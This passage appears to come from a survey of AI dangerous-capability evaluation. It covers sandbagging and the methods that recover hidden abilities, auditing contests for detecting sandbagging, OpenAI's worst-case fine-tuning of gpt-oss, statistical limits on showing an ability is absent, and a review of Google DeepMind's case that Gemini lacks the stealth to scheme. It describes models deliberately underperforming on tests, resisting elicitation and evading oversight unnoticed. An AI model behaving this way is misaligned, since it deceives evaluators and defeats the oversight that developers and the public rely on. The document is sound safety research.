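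Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. But demonstrations from a subject in which the model wasn't hiding any ability helped little, which is the same problem as with the ten dangerous tasks.

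Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes, worked much less well. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues found that models built to underperform could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

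These results may overstate how well elicitation works on real models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than one that a model hides for reasons of its own.

### When testers don't know which models are underperforming

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they tested was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors had to work out which models were. In this contest, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, another team prepared five models for them to test. Two underperformed on at least one test and three were honest, though the honest ones could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

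The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of a small, ordinary model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had expected it to be more capable and found its weakness suspicious. A probe pointed to the sandbagging model they missed, but they didn't trust the result because probes also reacted to double negatives.

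They then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. For each test, they fine-tuned on a single correct answer from a stronger model and looked for a jump in the score. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on tasks that use tools. They ran out of time to set up training for those tasks and cleared that model. They also still accused two of the honest models, so they judged two of the five models correctly. One honest model had gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and a reference model known to be honest had gained the same amount on a different test.

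After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that one demonstration per test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. The size of the gain on each test was a good guide to how much the model the auditors caught had been underperforming. But the gain could have misled them about the model they cleared, because that model gained 35 points from one demonstration and only 13 from the password.

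Training the two models to stop refusing requests recovered none of their lost performance. Underperformance can therefore survive training that removes refusals, which is a problem for the argument from helpful-only models. A developer who relied on that argument would have accepted the low scores.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task even if they don't suspect sandbagging. The higher score is the better estimate of ability, whether the extra 10 points come from an honest model or a sandbagging one. False accusations of sandbagging matter more to someone who wants to know whether models are deceiving their developers.

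An outside auditor may not have permission to train the model. The auditors in the game could also borrow correct answers from a stronger model, but an auditor of the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to borrow from. For open-ended research, people may be unable to write good example answers. The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to give error rates.

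### Changing a model's internal state

Some testers try to recover an ability by editing the model's internal state as it runs, which is called activation steering. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared steering with other methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study found prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code.

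Le and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because of how people did it. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and they look for the direction in which that list differs, on average, between honest and sandbagging answers. The state's position along that direction is a single number, which in one small model was −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it was honest. Ordinary steering shifts this number by a fixed amount. Their method, reference-grafting, sets it to the honest value.

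The difference matters because the ability comes back suddenly, at a threshold about 61% of the way from the sandbagging value to the honest one. For the small model that is

−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31.

Setting the number to 0 therefore leaves it below the threshold. This recovered only about a third of the lost performance, while setting it to 68 recovered 98%.

Across eleven password-locked models, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores, about the same as fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights, which has exposed hidden abilities in other experiments, recovered at most 3%. Grafting did not harm the models' honest answers. The same number can also be used to detect sandbagging. On a subject it had not been fitted to, it detected every sandbagged answer at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, but it failed when the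 sandbagging had a different cause from the one it was fitted to. Le and colleagues also compared honest and sandbagging states of the same model, which is easier than judging a group of unfamiliar models, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors had to.

The method needs examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers got by using the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough. Pairs from a harmless subject, school science, recovered about 90% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A real auditor has no password, so she would have no honest examples to use if the model never answered honestly.

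Grafting also failed on "circuit-broken" models, a harder kind that Hofstätter and colleagues designed to resist elicitation. On Le and colleagues' version, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the models still had the ability. On Hofstätter and colleagues' original version, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the software checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

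In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between the words of a text. They measured how closely the heads' activity varied together when a model was told to answer well and when it was told to answer badly, or sandbag. Within groups of related heads, these correlations were weaker during sandbagging. Switching off the heads whose correlations had weakened most recovered some of the lost performance, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was told to answer well.

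They then used a few correct examples to train small adjustments to those heads. The table gives accuracy on a four-option general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Sandbagging | Noise added | Fine-tuned | Heads adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

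Adjusting the heads was only slightly better than fine-tuning on average, but usually more consistent. On Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point, compared with 19 for fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues did not test whether their method would wrongly flag honest models. Like grafting, the method requires access to the model's internals and, for comparison, a situation in which the model answers honestly.

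Their results on password-locked models conflict with those of Le and colleagues. Fine-tuning reached only 18–39% accuracy and adjusting the heads about 52%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 51–58%. The number of training examples may explain part of this, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions and Niyigaba and colleagues used far fewer. A developer who had tried only fine-tuning would have reported a lower score than one who had tried only prompting, so trying several methods and reporting the highest score is safer.

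### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to directly estimate an upper limit on the capabilities of its model gpt-oss before publishing the weights. Anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it, so a test of the released version would have given little evidence about the danger. On one written biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts.

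In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, using the company's reinforcement-learning system. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag exercises.

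They compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside biology tests. The retrained model was also weaker than o3 overall in cybersecurity. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

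Wallace and colleagues still established only a lower limit on the worst case, because someone with more money or a better method might go further. But few attackers have a better reinforcement-learning system than OpenAI, so its researchers are a more convincing stand-in for an attacker than most. The comparison with o3 is less reliable, because if OpenAI underestimated o3, it will also have underestimated the danger of a model that scores just below it.

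OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other published models to see how much danger releasing it would add. It did not retrain those models, so it underestimated what they could do. This error overstates the danger that gpt-oss would add, which is safer than understating it.

### Gains after release

People can build better tools around a model without changing its weights. GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement on the buffer overflows came from new scaffolding. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser during its biology training because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model does not show how much it would gain from such tools, so testers have to try them separately.

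More computation can also help, but how much depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer. This did not improve scores further on the two tests they tried. But GPT-4 Turbo did better on the buffer overflows when given several attempts.

A simple example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. If it answers a thousand times, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote. But if a program can check each answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

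1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but may need a laboratory to check a biological procedure. Extra computation may therefore improve a model's ability in cyberattacks more easily than in biology.

Redwood Research doubts that any red team could substitute for several years of work by the whole machine-learning research community. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat its tests as elicitation methods improve and respond if the scores reach a dangerous level. OpenAI can't do this with copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so its estimate had to allow for future methods from the start.

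### Setting a safety margin

Since elicitation is imperfect, a developer needs a safety margin that covers capabilities the testers missed and capabilities others may add later. Suppose a developer considers its agent dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of fraud exercises. The agent completes 20% with plain prompting and 38% with the developer's best elicitation.

The developer has also tried its elicitation method on models whose true ability it knows, and the method recovered a share r of the gap between the plain score and the true one. If it recovers the same share here, the agent's true ability is

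20 + (38 − 20) / r.

With r = 0.94, the lowest of Le and colleagues' eleven results, this comes to about 39%. The developer then adds, say, 8 points for improvements before the next test, based on how much new scaffolding raised the previous model's score over a similar period. That makes 47%, just under the dangerous level.

The same calculation in reverse gives the elicited score at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards:

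20 + 0.94 × (50 − 8 − 20) ≈ 41.

The safety margin is therefore about 9 points, the distance from 41% to 50%.

But Le and colleagues achieved 94% using the password. If the developer's method works only as well as theirs did without the password, r is 0.28. The estimated ability is then 84%, and the developer should have acted at an elicited score of about 26%. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the value of r, since an agent that scores 38% is acceptable under the first assumption but far above the threshold under the second.

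The formula also fails if elicitation brings no improvement. An agent that stays at 20% whatever the testers do gets an estimate of 20% for any value of r. It may be that weak, or it may be like the circuit-broken models, which kept abilities that neither grafting nor fine-tuning could recover. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, as one would expect from Mahran's argument about imitation.

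### What would settle the question

In the recovery experiments, researchers had made the models underperform. A model that began sandbagging by itself during ordinary training would be a much better test, but nobody can produce one on demand. Redwood Research thinks that a few varied examples of artificial underperformance would help a lot, because if the same elicitation method works on all of them, its success probably doesn't depend on how the underperformance arose. However, the circuit-broken models suggest that an elicitation method's success may depend on this.

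Developers could also build up a record of predictions by publishing, before each release, the highest score they expect anyone to achieve on certain tests within two years. Outsiders would then try to beat those scores. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss suit this well because anyone can retrain them. If outsiders rarely exceeded the predictions, developers would have a measured basis for their safety margins. But if outsiders often exceeded the predictions by as much as the new scaffolding beat the first GPT-4 Turbo result, Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about upper limits would be justified in practice as well as in principle.

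Neither approach covers abilities that no person or model has demonstrated. Researchers can check whether a method recovers a hidden ability only if they already know the score it should reach, and no such score exists for these abilities.

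## How many failed attempts show that an ability is absent?

Testers can make only a limited number of attempts, however well they elicit a model's abilities. Suppose the office agent tries fifty times to get a forged invoice past a copy of the bank's check and fails every time. It may be unable to do it, but an agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would also fail all fifty about 60% of the time.

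### The limit after a run of failures

Let p be the agent's chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, the probability that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high p makes a long run of failures unlikely, so testers can rule out high values. By convention, they rule out every p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is

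p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
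| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10% |

Testers call this a limit at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how often the method avoids a mistake. If the agent's true rate were 5.8%, all fifty attempts would fail only 5% of the time. The 95% doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5.8%, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

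However many attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate stays above zero. So a developer who claims that an ability is absent has to name a success rate and explain why anything below it is acceptable, given how many attempts a thief could make.

### Early stopping and multiple abilities

A test that allows no successes will often reject a model that is weak enough. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. After one success, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.6% instead of 1%. The tester can't just add attempts until the result is acceptable, because each extra check gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

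In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided test. The tester starts by assuming that the success rate is at least some threshold p₀, and concludes that it is lower only if she sees too few successes for that assumption to be believable. They also derive a sequential version, in which she may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When the ability is absent, the sequential version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

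Suppose a tester uses a sequential test to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. After each attempt, she calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the lower rate than at the higher one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the ratio reaches 20, she stops and declares the rate to be below 1%. If the model's true rate is 1% or more, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

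A tester who sees no successes can stop after 332 attempts, and each success adds about 254 more. A fixed-length test would need 628 attempts, with up to two successes allowed, to pass a model with a 0.1% success rate at least 95% of the time.

Testing several abilities again raises the number of attempts needed. If a model succeeds 1% of the time at each of ten harmful tasks, and the tester makes 299 attempts at each, there is a 40% chance that the model will fail every attempt on at least one task and wrongly appear unable to do it. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 attempts per task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict version based on the Simes correction.

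The correction matters if the developer reports a separate verdict on each task. If it claims only that all ten rates are below 1%, 299 attempts per task are enough, because the developer would make that claim wrongly only if the model failed all 299 attempts at a task with a higher rate.

Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of an ability were too small to support the policy claims attached to them. Of the eight public test suites whose size Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, so none could show that a rate is below 0.1%. A model that gave harmful answers at that rate would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts.

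Kaur nevertheless defends such tests for common harms. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the regulator's probability for the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 answers lower it only to 44%.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testers could not feasibly establish the reliability of such software by statistical methods, because it would take far too much testing. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

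Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that one version can make up for errors in another. This approach depends on the versions failing independently.

Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability could be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These positions are compatible, since a modest level of reliability may take only a few thousand trials to demonstrate.

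AI testers have an advantage over those engineers when tasks are short. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 30,000 attempts at a brief question may be feasible. Long agent tasks are much harder to repeat. If each attempt takes two hours and the testers can run ten at a time, 299 attempts take two and a half days and 2,995 take 25 days. Some outside testers get only days with a model before its release and often share a connection with capped use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

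### Estimating rare outputs from smaller samples

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average success rate, which may hide large differences between requests. An average of 0.1% could mean that every request works one time in 1,000, or that one request in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that request can keep using it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took a single answer with no randomness, but for 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful. These models had safety training, so the experiment measured how reliably they refused rather than how much they could do. But a test of ability that makes one attempt at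 each task can miss rare successes in the same way.

Angell and colleagues also developed a way to measure rare answers with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 100 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer. The average of these weighted counts across all samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

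With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. The researchers tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering.

A developer also wants to know about requests that nobody has tried yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request in a small sample produces the harmful output. They then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate how the maximum will grow as users send more requests.

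They found that the negative logarithm of the worst probability usually shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each time the number of requests increases tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests works one time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, a fall of a quarter. For 100,000 requests, which is two more tenfold steps, the forecast is

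6.9 × 0.75² ≈ 3.9,

which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Small-scale testing would have produced almost no harmful outputs, but the forecast is that one request will work about once in every fifty attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of worst-case forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so it overestimated the risk more often.

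A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case, since it is the difference between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1%. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while deployed models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would come from the same source as the sample, which may not hold for attackers who change their approach when it fails.

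The method is also less suited to showing inability than to forecasting misuse. In most of the experiments, the harmful output was a fixed sentence, and researchers can compute its probability from the model even if it is tiny. A successful fraud can take countless forms, so testers would have to estimate its probability by running attempts, and they would have nothing to extrapolate from if every attempt failed.

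### Why more attempts may not help

Testers often write many versions of the same task, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Take 299 fraud tasks in groups of 25. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 88 independent tasks, and the limit on the success rate rises from 1% to 3.3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 12, and the limit is 22%. The correction is approximate, and testers have to estimate ρ from the results or assume a cautious value.

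Testers must also decide what to count as an attempt. In one test of its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that a reader can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per answer, even though each user receives individual answers. If an expert sends the office agent a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, Kaur would count the whole conversation as one attempt. A second attempt would need a different expert, or at least the same expert starting over.

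All the attempts may also fail for the same reason. If the office agent's email tool is broken, or the agent is sandbagging, 299 failures are no stronger evidence that the ability is absent than one failure. Extra attempts only give a more precise limit on the success rate in a set-up that no competent attacker would use. The same is true if elicitation is weak, or if the test tasks don't represent the real task well.

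Even small changes to the set-up can affect how often a model produces a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A limit based on thousands of attempts with the original wording would have been accurate for that wording but far too low for the new one.

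Sampling from several settings helps if the testers know which settings matter. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to certify a system across several environments depends on how widely the environments differ. Those tests still don't cover environments that nobody included. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability.

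### The same arithmetic for good conduct

The same formula applies to a record of good conduct, counting harmful acts instead of successes. The office agent's 200 clean tasks, those without a harmful act, put an upper bound of 1.5% on its rate of harmful acts. If it handles 1,000 similar tasks a month, the record is compatible with as many as 15 harmful acts a month. To show that the agent will average less than one harmful act in its next N tasks, the company needs a record of about 3N clean tasks.

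Records of use are much larger than sets of test results, but they contain only the harm that somebody noticed. If people notice a fraction d of harmful acts, the limit becomes approximately

3 / (n × d).

Suppose a model has a million conversations with no reported harm, and users would report one in every 100 harmful conversations. The upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is then 0.03%, or 300 in the million. For sabotage that nobody would notice, the chance of detection, d, is zero, so even the weeks of public use that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6 set no limit on how often it happens.

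### Choosing the number in advance

For a given threat, a developer can work out how many failures it needs before testing begins. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance that a thief who makes 25 independent attempts gets a payment past the bank. The agent's success rate per attempt must then be below

1 − 0.99^(1/25) ≈ 0.04%.

To show this at 95% confidence, testers need 7,452 failures in a row. If the bank locks the account after three attempts, a higher success rate per attempt is acceptable, and 895 failures in a row are enough. A built-in limit on attempts can therefore mean that an inability claim needs far fewer tests.

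The 95% is also a choice, and Kaur would base it on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the evidence then has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If a safe model's harm rate is half that of an unsafe one, this takes 915 clean results when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

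A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones well can provide more evidence in a few attempts than a weaker test does in many. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, and three independent failures reduce them by a factor of 729. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures would reduce the odds by a factor of only about eight.

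Testers can measure the 90% by running the same campaign on models known to have the ability, as a positive control. Kaur observes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the ability in them. The measured rate will be too high if the new model recognises tests and the control does not.

To settle a claim for a given threshold, the developer and its critics would therefore have to agree beforehand on the success rate, the set-ups, what counts as an independent attempt and how well the test must do on the control. If the new model's failures then met those terms, the two sides could still disagree about other set-ups, but not about what the failures showed in the agreed ones.

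For very rare harms, no practical number of attempts is conclusive. Suppose testers can make at most 100,000 attempts and want to distinguish a harm rate from one half as large. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result, meaning no harm in any attempt, shifts the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. In that case, Kaur recommends that the developer state that clean results can't certify the model and identify the other evidence it relies on.

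## Does failing a test task show inability in real use?

If the office agent fails 7,452 times in a row against a copy of the bank's check, the company has learned a lot about how the agent performs against the copy, but the real bank may differ. The real bank has staff the agent can write to, and an agent that has worked at the company for months may remember how earlier payments got approved. To claim that the agent would also fail in real use, the company needs a reason to think the copy is close enough to real conditions.

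Google DeepMind needed such a reason in 2025, when it argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers later examined the argument step by step.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They considered a model that the company uses internally, which might sabotage its code, sabotage its research or mislead the people who make its decisions. The argument has two premises:

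1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed) at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises hold, the model could not cause severe harm even if it had bad aims. This would remain true if the developer were wrong about one of the two abilities. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness. If errors in the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one judgement is right is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If both would be wrong together, for instance because the model failed both sets of tests on purpose, the chance is only 80%.

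Phuong and colleagues supported the second premise with 16 tests. Five measured stealth, or whether the model could reach an illicit goal without raising suspicion. The other eleven measured situational awareness. In most of those, an agent can finish its task only if it notices that its own settings prevent it from finishing and changes them. For example, its settings might restrict it to short answers when the task calls for a long one.

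Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the hardest stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for its immediate successors over the next four months. They also listed many doubts about their own argument.

| Step | Support offered | Doubts that Phuong and colleagues named |
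|---|---|---|
| Severe harm needs top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people | A model may be faster than people, have more opportunities or have some other superhuman skill; companies may oversee it less strictly |
| Severe harm needs basic situational awareness | Expert consensus | None |
| The model lacks the stealth | Five tests, with human scores for comparison | The tests may be too hard or too specific; the human scores are few and noisy; the model may be sandbagging or recognise the tests; scaffolding may improve |
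| The model lacks the awareness | Eleven tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific; the model may be sandbagging or recognise the tests; scaffolding may improve |

### Three questions about a failed test

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. Reviewers using this method break a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and accept it only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The six reviewers listed 20 doubts. Phuong and colleagues had already named ten of these, but had not estimated how much risk the doubts left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

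For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tests represent the ability in question, whether the model's poor result is robust, and whether that result carries over to real use. To answer these questions, they considered whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

| Question | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
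|---|---|---|
| Do the tests represent the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Is the poor result robust? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Does it carry over to real use? | Weak | Weak |

A model with a dangerous ability may still fail narrow tests, which makes a failure weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Sandbagging weakens the evidence in the same way. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and someone starts out 50% confident that the ability is absent. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises that confidence to about 90%. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, confidence rises only to about 61%. The reviewers did not publish numbers of this kind, because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlap.

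The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence, because a very stealthy model should have done much better on them. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it by planning badly. The other two measured stealth less directly. In one of these, current models influenced people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught, which they counted as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim.

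Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, in which the agent had to discover that a settings file was blocking its task. The reviewers estimated that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. Phuong and colleagues had described situational awareness as knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new ones, but they did not argue that the tests covered all three.

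A model can also fail these tests for reasons other than lack of awareness. It may notice the setting but use its tools too poorly to change it, give up too soon, or leave it alone. Inferring from a failure that the model was unaware would be like inferring that the office agent doesn't know who approves payments because it never wrote to that person.

### What the rest of the system adds

The weakest step was the one from the tests to real use. The reviewers wrote their own description of an AI system at work inside a company. It has eleven components, including the language model, the software that assembles its prompts, its memory, its tools, its access permissions, the monitors and the people who review its work.

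These components can supply some of what the model lacks. A model that could not work out how a company oversees it may not need to if an employee has put the relevant document in its prompt. It may also learn about its surroundings over many sessions, whereas most of the awareness tests lasted only one. The other components can also make up for some lack of stealth, since a long series of actions may do harm even if each one looks harmless to a monitor.

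The reviewers somewhat overstate their complaint that the tests mainly examined the model in isolation. The awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its settings and some of its own code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the tests on a later model, with scaffolding that helped it plan and reflect. But both set-ups lacked the accumulated memory, permissions and human colleagues of a real deployment, so the objection about real use still holds.

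### Does severe harm require stealth?

Even perfect tests would support only the second premise. To support the first, Phuong and colleagues compared the model to an employee. They argued that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. In their diagram, they cite "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers said the paper contains only a short paragraph making the comparison, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

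The reviewers offered two main counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

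In each case, one harmful change got past the ordinary controls and reached systems where it could do great damage, without anyone having to hide anything.

How much these cases prove depends on what counts as severe harm. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set theirs at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, so it is not a counter-example. CrowdStrike's update meets the reviewers' threshold but may not meet Google DeepMind's description.

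Both cases were also accidents. They refute any claim that ordinary oversight never lets through a change that causes enormous damage, but they don't show how often someone trying to cause such damage would succeed. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 after one of its traders concealed his positions. That case is closer to the threat Google DeepMind had in mind, because the trader deliberately evaded oversight.

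There is also little evidence that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that the cited papers support the weaker claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but don't establish how much. One of those papers describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model finding an unintended way to score well in training.

The reviewers described several scenarios in which an employee's mistake makes both abilities unnecessary. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has an open internet connection and overly broad permissions. Anthropic's testing incidents, disclosed three months later, were similar but caused much less harm. Anthropic had told those models that they were in a simulation, so a model's false belief about its situation may even contribute to the harm it does.

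The main claim in Phuong and colleagues' diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", covers accidents as well as scheming, though they could reply that they were writing only about scheming. The reviewers understood from Google DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional, because the company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm in either case. If so, the argument is partly about inability and partly what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, because it depends on restrictions outside the model. The company therefore needs evidence that its oversight works.

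### The circularity objection

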